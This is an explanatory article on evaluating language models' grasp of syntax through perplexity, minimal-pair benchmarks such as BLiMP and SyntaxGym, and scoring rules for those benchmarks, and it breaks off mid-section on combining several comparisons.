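# Measuring syntactic generalisation in language models with minimal pairs, bracketing F1 and perplexity

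## What perplexity measures and why it can miss grammar

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token of a text, and so to whole sentences. Tokens are the pieces into which software splits a text before a model processes it; a common word is usually one token and a rare word several. Language models include both the large models behind chatbots and much older programs that count short word sequences in a collection of texts. Researchers usually judge a language model by its perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text that was not in its training data.

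Perplexity averages over every word, and grammar is only one of the things that make words predictable. Researchers therefore also use two measures of syntactic generalisation, or applying a grammatical rule correctly to sentences not seen in training. Minimal-pair tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Bracketing F1 compares the phrase structure researchers obtain from a model with the structure a linguist assigns.

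### From word probabilities to perplexity

A model scores a sentence one word at a time. The probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

$$P(w_1 \ldots w_N) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their standard textbook, give a small case. Their model comes from queries to a restaurant-information system and takes only the previous word into account. For "I want English food" the product is 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, or about 0.000031, where the last factor is the probability that the sentence ends there. Products like this soon become too small to handle, so researchers work with logarithms. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability given what precedes it:

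$$S(w_i) = -\log_2 P(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm has base 2. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/8 has 3 bits. The five factors in the restaurant example have surprisals of 2.0, 1.6, 9.8, 1.0 and 0.6 bits. They add up to 15 bits, about two thirds of which come from the word "English". Surprisal also predicts how much difficulty people have with a word as they read.

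Perplexity is the inverse geometric mean of the word probabilities, which is the same as 2 raised to the average surprisal:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = P(w_1 \ldots w_N)^{-1/N} = 2^{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i S(w_i)}$$

The restaurant sentence has an average surprisal of 3 bits over its five predictions, so its perplexity is 8. This means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to pick among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on held-out articles. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, compared with 170 for the one that used the previous word and 109 for the one that used the previous two. Unlike perplexities, surprisals add up across words, as *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) explains, so it is easier to do the arithmetic in bits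 and convert to perplexity at the end.

Two perplexities are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary and the researchers count the same units. For example, a model with a perplexity of 10 per token, on text that averages 1.3 tokens per word, has a perplexity per word of 10^1.3, or about 20. The second figure is higher only because the same total log-probability is divided by the number of words instead of the number of tokens.

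Researchers still have good reasons to use perplexity. It needs no annotated data, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that lower perplexity on short texts consistently goes with better performance on short-text tasks, though the link is much weaker for long texts. Perplexity also remains a central measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as the common metric for comparing AI developers and informing shared safety standards.

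### What the average hides

English verbs agree in number with their subjects, and the subject is not always the nearest noun. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", even though the singular "cabinet" is closer. Psycholinguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor because people sometimes mistakenly make the verb agree with it.

In an invented example, a model has a perplexity of 20 on a long test text, which is an average surprisal of 4.32 bits per word. One word in 1,000 is a verb with an attractor between it and its subject, and at these verbs the model gives the right form a probability of 0.2 and the wrong form 0.1. A second model is identical except that it gives the right form a probability of 0.05 at these verbs. It therefore ranks the wrong form higher every time, while the first model always ranks the right form higher. The surprisal of the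 right form is 4.32 bits in the second model and 2.32 in the first. This 2-bit difference at one word in 1,000 adds 0.002 bits per word to the average, so the second model's perplexity is about 20.03.

A loss this small is easy to offset on other words. The two perplexities would be equal if the second model gave just twenty other words in every thousand a probability about 7 per cent higher than before, saving a tenth of a bit on each. The savings could come from anything, such as a stock phrase, a familiar name or a fact.

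Marvin and Linzen (2018) argued in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* that perplexity combines many sources of success at predicting the next word, including common word combinations, meaning, the speaker's purpose and syntax. Most sentences are grammatically simple and most words are predictable from their neighbours, so a model lowers its perplexity mainly by getting word combinations and meaning right. Some examples in Jurafsky and Martin's *Large Language Models* (2026) show how prediction depends on more than syntax. Predicting the last word of "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by flowers" requires knowing that peonies are flowers, and completing "The square root of 4 is" requires arithmetic. Syntax helps in both sentences by ruling out a verb at the end, but almost any model can do that.

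Hard cases are rare in ordinary text. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, collected about 1.35 million present-tense verbs from Wikipedia and trained small neural networks to predict from the preceding words whether each verb would be singular or plural. One network received only the common nouns, in order. It had almost no access to syntax but still chose correctly in about 95 per cent of cases, because sentences are often short and the verb is often right beside its subject. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the same network was wrong 46 per cent of the time. The network that received all the words was wrong in 0.83 per cent of all cases, and in the attractor cases it was wrong 6.5 per cent of the time with a singular subject and 5.4 per cent with a plural one. Even an average over verbs alone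 therefore hides most of the difference between a system with access to syntactic cues and one without. If one word in fifty were a present-tense verb like these, and 5 per cent of those were hard, the hard cases would make up one word in 1,000, the rate in the invented example.

In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about copying strings of 0s and 1s. It covers Transformers, the design behind nearly all current large language models, under conditions that most of them meet. If such a model copies some endless string with complete certainty at every length, there must be other strings, at every sufficient length, that it copies wrongly while its average surprisal on them approaches zero. The researchers tested a small Transformer of their own and Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's open models, on a long row of 0s and the same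 row ending in a 1. As the row grew, the probability of copying the final 1 correctly collapsed, while the average surprisals of the two strings drew together, though the results for Gemma were noisier. A mistake at one position adds a bounded number of bits to the total surprisal, and the average divides those bits by an ever larger length.

Perplexity can also mislead because it depends on how confident a model is, whereas a minimal-pair comparison depends only on which form the model finds more probable. Veličković and colleagues analyse the simplest case, in which a model chooses between two options, always with the same confidence. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.999 has a perplexity of about 2.0, the same as if it gave each option a probability of 0.5. Its perplexity is this high because it gives the correct option a probability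 of only 0.001 whenever it is wrong. A model that is right only 80 per cent of the time, with a confidence of 0.8, has a lower perplexity of about 1.65, so it would rank higher.

These arguments show that perplexity can miss a grammatical failing, but not whether it often does so in practice, since a model that improves at everything may improve at agreement too. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) did find a substantial dissociation between perplexity and scores on syntactic tests.

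### Grammatical is not the same as probable

Rare constructions and misplaced confidence are faults of a summary statistic. There is an older objection to using probability as a guide to grammar at all. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957) the linguist Noam Chomsky set two sentences side by side:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Chomsky's sentences "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" are both nonsense, yet any speaker of English recognises the first as grammatical and the second as not. He concluded that being grammatical is a different property from being meaningful or likely, which still holds. He also concluded that any statistical model would have to reject both sentences on the same grounds, since presumably neither had ever occurred in English. *Furious sleeping continues* (Language Log, 2023)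 points out that ordinary statistical methods had refuted this second claim by the late 1990s. A model that generalises beyond exact word sequences can give the first sentence the higher probability without having seen either. The original pair is now useless as a test because people have quoted the first sentence online so many times, so anyone repeating the experiment needs a new pair.

The objection still holds in one respect, because no probability threshold separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The reason, as Marvin and Linzen note, is that there are infinitely many grammatical sentences. The probabilities of all sentences sum to one, so at most a thousand sentences can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, and at most a million can have a probability of one in a million or more. Almost all grammatical English sentences therefore fall below any threshold above zero.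 A useful model also should not give every ungrammatical sentence a probability of zero, because people make mistakes and the model has to handle them.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, put the relation into a formula. A speaker has a message *m* and either puts it into words according to the grammar (*g* = 1) or makes an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a string of words *s* is then a sum over the messages and errors that could have produced it:

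$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

A sentence can be improbable because it contains an error or because few people would want to express its message, and the second cause can outweigh the first. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, assigns higher surprisal to "The moons emerge", which is grammatical, than to "The moon emerge", which is not. People mostly write about one moon. If two sentences carry nearly the same message, though, the probability of the message, *P(m)*, hardly differs between them, and most of the difference in surprisal comes from the error. This is the argument for comparing sentences only in closely matched pairs. Chomsky's point still holds, but probability can be evidence about grammar when everything else that affects it is held nearly constant.

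### Constituents and trees

Grammatical rules such as agreement apply to groups of words, and linguists call a group that functions as a unit a constituent. In the sentence about the keys, "the keys to the cabinet" is a constituent: one can replace it with "they", and it can stand as a whole before other verbs. The neighbouring words "cabinet are" form no such unit. Jurafsky and Martin, in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing* (2026), describe two equivalent ways of showing how constituents nest. One is a parse tree, a diagram that branches from the whole sentence down to its words, and the other is a set of brackets:

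[ [ [The keys] [to [the cabinet]] ] [are [on [the table]]] ]

Each pair of brackets encloses one constituent. The first large group inside the outermost brackets is the subject, and the second is the verb phrase. "Keys" is the subject's main noun, while "cabinet" is inside the phrase that begins with "to". A rule based on this structure selects "keys" however many nouns come between it and the verb, whereas the rule "agree with the last noun" selects "cabinet". Researchers take reference trees from treebanks, which are collections of sentences with their parse trees. Usually a parser, a program that assigns trees, produces a first version and linguists correct it by hand.

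Of the two added measures, minimal pairs test whether a model gives the grammatical form a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Collections such as BLiMP and SyntaxGym apply this test on a large scale. The other measure, bracketing F1, shows how closely a model's trees match linguists' trees in a treebank by measuring the overlap between their brackets. Because a language model produces probabilities and no trees, researchers must first derive a tree from it.

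### Who runs these tests

Much of the work compares model designs. Hu and colleagues' 2020 study covered 20 combinations of model type and amount of training data, to separate the effect of design from the effect of more text. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) applies minimal pairs to models that develop their own sentence structures as they learn to predict text. Linguists are also interested in which grammatical rules can be learned from exposure to language. According to the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, children hear too little evidence to learn certain rules, so some grammatical knowledge must be innate. A model that learns such a rule from text bears on that claim, and *Exploring Gaps in the APS* (2025) tests one of the rare constructions in dispute. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026) reports that minimal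 pairs are the most common syntactic test in research that uses language models to study how infants learn syntax, but that their value as a sign of genuine syntactic ability is still debated. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) uses the pairs to examine how grammatical ability varies with the resources available for a language and with post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

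## Writing sentence pairs that test one grammatical rule

A minimal pair tests a rule only if the rule alone explains why a model prefers one sentence to the other. Researchers have to choose a rule, write or find sentences that show it, decide how many versions of each sentence to compare, and check that native speakers agree on which versions are grammatical.

### Choosing the rule

Most tests target rules that depend on how words group into constituents. Subject-verb agreement is the most familiar. Marvin and Linzen tested it with pairs such as this one, where the asterisk is linguists' usual mark for an ungrammatical sentence:

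- The farmer near the parents smiles.
- \*The farmer near the parents smile.

Other tests concern licensing, where a word may appear only if another expression in the sentence permits it. "Ever" is a negative polarity item, which means, roughly, that it needs a negative expression such as "no" to license it. The position of the negative expression matters too:

- No authors that the security guards like have ever been famous.
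- \*The authors that no security guards like have ever been famous.

Both sentences have "no" before "ever", so checking for an earlier negative word does not distinguish them. A negative phrase licenses "ever" only if the next larger constituent around it also contains "ever". That constituent is the whole sentence in the grammatical example, but in the ungrammatical one it is the relative clause about the security guards, which ends before "ever".

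A filler-gap dependency links a phrase near the front of a clause (the filler) to an empty position later on (the gap). Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, give this pair:

- Brett knew what many waiters find.
- \*Brett knew that many waiters find.

"Find" needs an object. "What" serves as the object in the grammatical sentence, and the other sentence has none.

Testing one construction is seldom enough, because a model can get it right with the wrong rule. A model that makes every verb agree with the first noun would choose the right verb in the example with the farmer and the parents. Marvin and Linzen therefore added sentences such as "The bankers knew the officer smiles", where the first noun is not the subject of "smiles". They also wrote every combination of singular and plural nouns, to catch models that favour singular verbs, which are more frequent, or expect a plural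 verb after any two nouns.

The minimal-pair format limits which rules researchers can test. BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, has 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs, grouped into 12 grammatical phenomena. Warstadt and colleagues required the two sentences in each pair to have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. Ellipsis, the omission of words that a listener can recover, usually shortens a sentence, so BLiMP covers only a few special cases of it. SyntaxGym, an online collection of syntactic tests, also has gaps. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues found that their tests in the collection covered 16 of the 47 phenomena in an introductory syntax textbook.

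### Corpus, template or hand

Researchers can take test sentences from real text. To build their Wikipedia collection, Linzen and colleagues only had to note the number of each verb, without identifying its subject. They kept 90 per cent of the examples for testing so that rare constructions would appear often enough to study. Their network got the verb's number wrong 3.2 per cent of the time when there was one attractor and no relative clause before the verb. The error rate was 25 per cent when the attractor was inside a relative clause that lacked "that", as in "The landmarks this article lists here are".

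Warstadt and colleagues point out that this method does not generalise beyond agreement. Marvin and Linzen note that finding the hard sentences in a corpus requires a parser, and parsers make more mistakes on complicated sentences. Natural sentences can also contain clues to the right answer that have nothing to do with grammar.

Marvin and Linzen used templates instead. Their template for simple agreement consists of "the", a noun from a list that includes "author" and "pilot", and a verb from a list that includes "laughs" and "smiles". A program generates every combination. All their templates gave about 350,000 pairs. Separate lists for living and non-living subjects kept out sentences like "the apple laughs". Warstadt and colleagues built BLiMP in a similar way, with a vocabulary of more than 3,000 words, compared with fewer than 200 in earlier template-made sets. They labelled each word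 with its grammatical and semantic features so the program could choose words that fit together. Templates are still in use. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* describes PoSH-Bench (2026), which has 4,500 template-made pairs in nine categories.

Templates still produce odd sentences, such as BLiMP's "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues consider this harmless because both sentences of a pair are equally implausible. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) question this in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*. They cite evidence that implausible content affects people's judgments even when people only choose between two sentences, and they ask how anyone could rule out an interaction between the odd meaning and the rule. They also object that sentences from one template have essentially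 the same structure. A set of 1,000 pairs from one template therefore tests a model on many words in one construction, but gives little evidence about other constructions that follow the same rule.

SyntaxGym's sentences are mostly written by hand, in test suites that each target one construction and usually have 20 to 30 items. Gauthier, Hu and colleagues (2020) preferred writing by hand because many constructions are very hard to reduce to a template. They give the example of garden-path sentences, which lead a reader into a wrong analysis and depend on fine details of word meaning and knowledge of the world. But in a suite of 25 items, each item is worth 4 percentage points, so a small difference between two models on one suite means little.

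### Two conditions or four

A SyntaxGym item is a group of sentences that share their content words, and each version of the item is a condition. The test compares surprisal at the critical region, the word or words where the versions should differ if the model has learned the rule. Gauthier and colleagues illustrate this with an agreement item in four conditions, where the critical region is the verb:

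| Condition | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Singular subject, matching verb | The farmer near the clerks knows many people |
| Singular subject, wrong verb | \*The farmer near the clerks know many people |
| Plural subject, matching verb | The farmers near the clerk know many people |
| Plural subject, wrong verb | \*The farmers near the clerk knows many people |

A model passes the item only if the matching verb has the lower surprisal after each subject. A model that always finds "knows" more probable than "know" would get half the pairs right if researchers scored them separately, but it would fail every item under the stricter rule. Guessing would pass one item in four instead of one pair in two. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues put chance performance at about 25 per cent across their suites.

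Keeping the content words the same within an item also removes much of the noise. Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, in *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, explain why with the garden-path sentence "The old man the walls", in which "man" is a verb meaning "to staff". They compare it with "The old manned the walls", where the verb is obvious. In either sentence "the walls" can follow only if the word before it is a verb. If *C* is the preceding context and *V* stands for "the last word was a verb", then the surprisal of "the walls" is approximately:

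$$S(\text{the walls} \mid C) \approx -\log_2 P(\text{the walls} \mid V, C) - \log_2 P(V \mid C)$$

The first term measures how predictable "the walls" is after such a verb. It varies greatly from item to item but is almost the same for "man" and "manned", so subtracting one surprisal from the other leaves mainly the second term. The second term measures how strongly the context points to a verb, which is what the test is meant to measure.

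Some four-condition tests also remove the effect of word frequency. Wilcox and colleagues start from "As the doctor studied the book, the nurse walked into the office" and make the other versions by removing "as", the second clause, or both. "As" signals that another clause is coming, so a full stop after "book" should be more surprising with "as", and the clause about the nurse should be more surprising without it. Each comparison measures surprise at the same words, so their overall frequency cannot explain the difference. An agreement pair does not control for frequency in this way, because "know" and "knows" differ in frequency.

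A syntax test can also compare four versions of a sentence that are all grammatical. In "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home", "found" is surprising because "kicked" looked like the main verb. Replacing "kicked" with "forgotten" should make "found" less surprising, and so should adding "who was" before "kicked". Hu, Gauthier and colleagues also required that replacing "kicked" with "forgotten" make less difference when "who was" is present, since "who was" already makes the structure clear.

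The number of versions can also depend on the language. Georgian nouns change form according to their role in the sentence. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026) uses sets of three noun forms, one correct and two incorrect. A model passes if it gives the correct form the highest probability, which would happen one time in three by guessing.

### Matching the pair in meaning

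Even a pair that differs in one word can mislead if its two sentences suggest different messages. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues work out the consequences for test design using eight short strings, made by choosing "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical. The eight include the pair from the previous section, in which GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to "\*The moon emerge".

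Their formula shows when a comparison works. Let *s* be a grammatical sentence with message *m*, and let *s′* be an ungrammatical string. Let ε be the probability that a speaker makes an error, and *K* the number of different errors that are possible. Under the assumption that errors are rare and about equally common for every message, the two probabilities are approximately:

$$P(s) \approx (1-\varepsilon)\,P(m) \qquad\qquad P(s') \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{K}\,P(\mathcal{M}_1)$$

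Here *P*(𝓜₁) is the total probability of all the messages whose grammatical sentence is one error away from *s′*. If *m* accounts for most of that total, *P*(*m*) cancels in the ratio of the two strings' probabilities, and the grammatical sentence is much more probable than the ungrammatical one, however unusual its message is. If the sentence for a much more common message is also one error away from *s′*, the ungrammatical string can be more probable.

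To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that speakers make an error once in 100 sentences, that five errors are equally likely each time, and that people mention one moon 1,000 times as often as several. If the message about several moons has probability *p*, then "The moons emerge" has a probability of about 0.99*p*. "\*The moon emerge" is one error away from both that sentence and "The moon emerges", so its probability is 0.01/5 × (*p* + 1,000*p*), or about 2*p*. The ungrammatical string is therefore about twice as probable as "The moons emerge". "The moon emerges" has a probability of about 990*p*, which makes it almost 500 times as probable as the ungrammatical string.

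Hu, Wilcox and colleagues require that the ungrammatical string in a minimal pair very probably be a failed attempt to express the message of the grammatical sentence, and that it contain only one error. Their example of a bad pair is "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "\*He went to the store herself". A model could reasonably assign the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability, because a message about "he" is much more common than one about a person named Cordelia.

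### Testing the account on 280,000 pairs

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 English and Chinese pairs. They used GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B for English, and a Chinese GPT-2 and a Chinese version of Llama-3-8B for Chinese.

If probability depended only on grammar, all ungrammatical strings would have about the same very low probability. If it also depends on the message, both sentences in a pair should be fairly probable when their message is common and improbable when it is rare. Across BLiMP, SyntaxGym and four other sets, the log-probabilities of the two sentences correlated strongly, and the correlation generally weakened as the sentences became less similar in meaning. The researchers measured that similarity with a separate model that represents sentences with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers.

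The account also predicts that the difference in log-probability within a pair should follow the difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences. The researchers tested this on existing ratings, in which people had scored each sentence alone on a seven-point scale. The English sentences came from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and the Chinese ones from a syntax textbook. Some of the published pairs were poorly matched, such as "The apples fell just a short fall to the lower deck" and "\*The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence", so the researchers first dropped the quarter of the pairs that differed most in wording. Human and model differences then correlated in both languages. The account also predicts a weaker correlation for less closely matched pairs, which appeared in the English data but not clearly in the Chinese data. The researchers suggest that the Chinese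 pairs varied less in similarity, that Chinese speakers may weigh different factors, or that the Chinese model of sentence meaning was poor. The Chinese data were also a weak test because they had only 213 pairs, compared with 1,883 in English.

The last prediction is that probability should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they are not compared in matched pairs. The researchers pooled the sentences of five English collections and scored each one by its probability, both uncorrected and with corrections such as dividing by sentence length or adjusting for word frequency. They measured separation by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. No score had an AUC above 0.75, while the models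 chose correctly in about 80 per cent of matched pairs. These figures are roughly comparable because both are success rates for comparing two sentences. Matching improved the rate by only about five points over the best corrected score, and by more over the others.

### The objection that people need no comparison

The linguist Evelina Leivada and colleagues argue that minimal pairs don't show that models are sensitive to grammaticality in the way people are. People can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without seeing a correct version beside it, so in the researchers' view a model that needs the correct version already differs from people. The researchers also argue that if probability reflected grammatical knowledge, some threshold should divide grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but no threshold does this well.

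Hu, Wilcox and colleagues reply that we should expect poor separation even from a model that has learned the grammar, because its probabilities also reflect how common each message is. They add that a fair test has to suit the system under test. One alternative is to ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, but that also tests whether it has learned what "grammatical" means. A model that had never seen the word would fail, however much it had learned about sentence structure.

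This answers the argument about thresholds, but it does not show that a model can judge single sentences, which is the ability Leivada and colleagues have in mind. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) provides some evidence on that ability, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes that judged single sentences against a fixed threshold generally did worse than comparing probabilities within pairs. On some BLiMP sets, though, the probes distinguished the sentences better than probability did. Models therefore carry some information about grammaticality that probability does not reveal, but pairs remain the more sensitive test overall. Pairs can show that a rule affects a model's predictions, which is a narrower claim than that the model judges sentences as people do.

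### Asking native speakers

Linguists assign the labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical", and ordinary speakers do not always agree with them. Warstadt and colleagues checked BLiMP by showing five pairs from each of its sets to 20 native speakers of English in the United States, who chose the more acceptable sentence in each pair. The majority choice matched the label for 96.4 per cent of the pairs. The researchers kept a set only if the majority matched the label on at least four of its five pairs, and they rejected two sets. Because the check covered 335 of the 67,000 pairs, it can find faults in the templates but not in individual sentences.

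Individual speakers matched the labels only 88.6 per cent of the time, so a model's score is better compared with this figure than with 100 per cent. Marvin and Linzen, who ran a similar experiment, warn against treating human accuracy as an upper limit, since people make agreement errors and a model could make fewer.

Disagreement over a label suggests that the pair is bad. The sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry* include "Sarah counted the change accurately" and "Sarah accurately counted the change", with the second marked as ungrammatical. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues show that speakers rated them 1.23 and 1.21 on a standardised acceptability scale. A model with no preference between them would match the speakers, but the test would count half of its answers as wrong.

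*QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues, 2025) uses speaker judgments to check a test of Quebec French. The researchers took examples of correct and incorrect usage from an online guide by the Quebec government's language office and arranged them by hand into 1,761 pairs, all of which were judged by twelve native speakers. Agreement, measured as the average share of speakers who sided with the majority, was 96.08 per cent for the choice between the verb endings "-é" and "-er", which sound alike, but only 69.84 per cent for prepositions without an object after them. Twelve people choosing at random would reach about 61 per cent, so speakers agreed little about those prepositions. Such checks are especially necessary for pairs taken from an official guide, because it describes how its writers think people should write.

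### When a simple baseline passes

A model that cannot represent syntax should do poorly on a test of syntax. The usual check is an n-gram model, which predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words. A 5-gram model uses four, so it cannot connect a verb to a subject ten words earlier. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues designed most of their SyntaxGym criteria so that a 5-gram model could not beat chance. On BLiMP, where guessing would score 50 per cent, a 5-gram model scored 61.2 per cent overall but 79.5 per cent on irregular verb forms. In a pair like "Aaron broke the unicycle" and "\*Aaron broken the unicycle", the neighbouring words are enough to identify the grammatical sentence.

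An n-gram model's failure on a test does not prove that the test requires syntax, because the model may have failed for lack of data. The 5-gram model that Marvin and Linzen trained scored only 79 per cent on sentences as simple as "The author laughs", where choosing the right verb form requires looking at no more than two adjacent words. Many of the subject-verb combinations had never appeared in its 90 million words of training text, so it fell back on whichever verb form was more common.

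Vázquez Martínez and colleagues therefore looked for shortcuts. In four of BLiMP's six sets on subject-verb agreement, the verb is right beside its subject. In the other two, the subject is always the first noun, so "agree with the first noun" solves them. The researchers then wrote a simple rule for each of the 67 sets, using only word positions or the presence of certain words. The rules averaged 84.35 per cent accuracy and were perfect on 14 sets. Such rules averaged 93.97 per cent on Zorro, a similar test with a simpler vocabulary. Choosing the sentence whose third-last word is "the" solves one of Zorro's sets.

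The researchers wrote these rules knowing the correct answers, and they do not claim that language models use them. The rules show that a system can score high on those sets without having learned any structure. The same paper also compares systems that learned from text. BabyBERTa is a small Transformer trained on about five million words of speech to children. The researchers trained two 5-gram models on the same speech, one on the words and one on their parts of speech. At least one of them beat BabyBERTa on about a third of BLiMP's sets.

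As an alternative, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend 519 sentence types from *Linguistic Inquiry* and a syntax textbook, with eight hand-written examples of each. They formed 2,391 pairs from these, on which language models fell further short of people than they did on BLiMP. A model that predicted each word from only the two before it, with a correction for word frequency, did about as well as BabyBERTa.

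Hu, Wilcox and colleagues reply that such pairs are not matched closely enough in meaning. A model may fail them because the sentences express messages of different probability, so the test may underestimate what the model has learned about grammar. This is a good reason to be cautious about the recommended sentences, but it does not affect the result on BLiMP, where pairs can be well matched and still too easy. Pairs need checking for both faults, since a pair can have one without the other.

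### Pairs in other languages

*RuBLiMP* (2024) lists several ways researchers have built pair sets in other languages: filling templates from a dictionary, translating an English dictionary and its templates, taking examples from linguistics publications, taking sentences from treebanks, and changing one feature of sentences from ordinary text. Translation is risky because a rule of English may not hold in another language.

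*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) contains 128,321 automatically generated pairs in 101 languages, all testing agreement between a subject and a verb or participle. The program that generated them finds subjects and verbs in Universal Dependencies, a collection of treebanks for many languages. It then looks up a form of the verb with the wrong number, person or gender and puts it in the sentence.

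In Turkish, this step can produce a grammatical sentence, because a plural subject can take a singular verb and usually does. In the treebanks, 16.1 per cent of Turkish verbs that followed a plural subject were plural, compared with 98.9 per cent in Dutch. A test made on the English pattern would penalise a model for preferring the more common correct form. Jumelet and colleagues therefore had the program count how often subjects and verbs match in each language, separately for each feature and word order. It discards a case if agreement turns out not to be required, and keeps it if there are too few examples to decide. In 14 of the 101 languages, no case passed the test for definite agreement. With so many languages, the researchers could check only samples by hand.

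MultiBLiMP covers many languages, but *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes it as fairly simple, since small monolingual models average 95.8 per cent across European languages. Scores that high leave little room to rank better models. The paper also reports that some Indonesian pairs require judging plausibility rather than grammar, and that models scored as low as 17 per cent on some constructions in JBLiMP, a Japanese set, where guessing would score 50. A score that far below chance suggests that something other than the rule makes the ungrammatical sentence more probable.

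Results on agreement also do not carry over to other rules. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests polarity items in many languages and compares six models on its own pairs and on MultiBLiMP's agreement pairs. In Greek, the models averaged 98.6 per cent on agreement and 87.5 per cent on polarity items. In Icelandic, they averaged 86.4 and 66.7 per cent, but *BLiMPPI* has only 47 Icelandic pairs, so one pair changes a model's score by about two points.

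## Turning a model's probabilities into a minimal-pair score

A scoring rule turns a model's probabilities into a pass or fail on each item, then combines the passes into one number. Two teams that run the same sentences through the same model can publish different scores if they use different rules.

### Comparing whole sentences

BLiMP's rule compares the two sentences of a pair as wholes. The log probability of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

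$$\log P(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher total log probability, or equivalently the lower total surprisal. Its accuracy is the share of pairs it passes, and chance accuracy is 50 per cent.

This rule works for any pair, since nobody has to decide which word reveals the error. Its weakness is that the words after the error also affect the score. Warstadt and colleagues illustrate this with "The cats are numerous" and "\*The cats is numerous". Suppose that after "The cats" a model gives "is" a surprisal of 2 bits and "are" 3 bits, and that "numerous" has 14 bits after "is" but only 10 after "are", because "are numerous" is a much more common phrase. The last two words then add up to 16 bits in the ungrammatical sentence and 13 in the grammatical one, so the model passes the pair despite preferring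 the wrong verb.

### Comparing surprisal at one point

The alternative is to measure surprisal only at the critical region *R*, given the context *C* before it. If the region has several words, their surprisals add up:

$$S(R \mid C) = -\log_2 P(R \mid C) = \sum_{w_i \in R} S(w_i)$$

Researchers can compare two words in the same context, such as "eats" and "eat" after "The cat", or the same word in two contexts, such as "eats" after "The cat" and after "The cats". SyntaxGym's agreement suites change the verb, while its reflexive pronoun suites change the context. For example, "herself" should be less surprising after "The author next to the senators hurt" than after "The authors next to the senator hurt".

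Either way, the error has to appear at the critical word and no earlier, which is not the case in many of BLiMP's sets. Warstadt and colleagues compared the scoring rules on the sets that meet this condition and found broadly similar averages, but results for individual models differed more. With whole-sentence scoring, Transformer-XL, a language model from 2019, did much worse on subject-verb agreement, on agreement between words like "that" and their nouns, and on binding, the rules for what a pronoun such as "himself" can refer to. The words after the error probably often reversed a correct preference. GPT-2, by contrast, did better on binding with whole-sentence scoring.

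### Combining several comparisons

Most SyntaxGym items need more than one comparison. In the garden-path item from the previous section, "found" is surprising after "The child kicked in the chaos" because "kicked" looked like the main verb. The table gives invented surprisals, in bits, for "found" for two models.

| Condition | Beginning of the sentence | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The child kicked in the chaos found | 12 | 12 |
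| B | The child forgotten in the chaos found | 9 | 9 |
| C | The child who was kicked in the chaos found | 8 | 11 |
| D | The child who was forgotten in the chaos found | 7.5 | 7 |

A model passes the item only if all of these inequalities hold:

$$S_B < S_A \qquad\qquad S_C < S_A \qquad\qquad S_C - S_D < S_A - S_B$$

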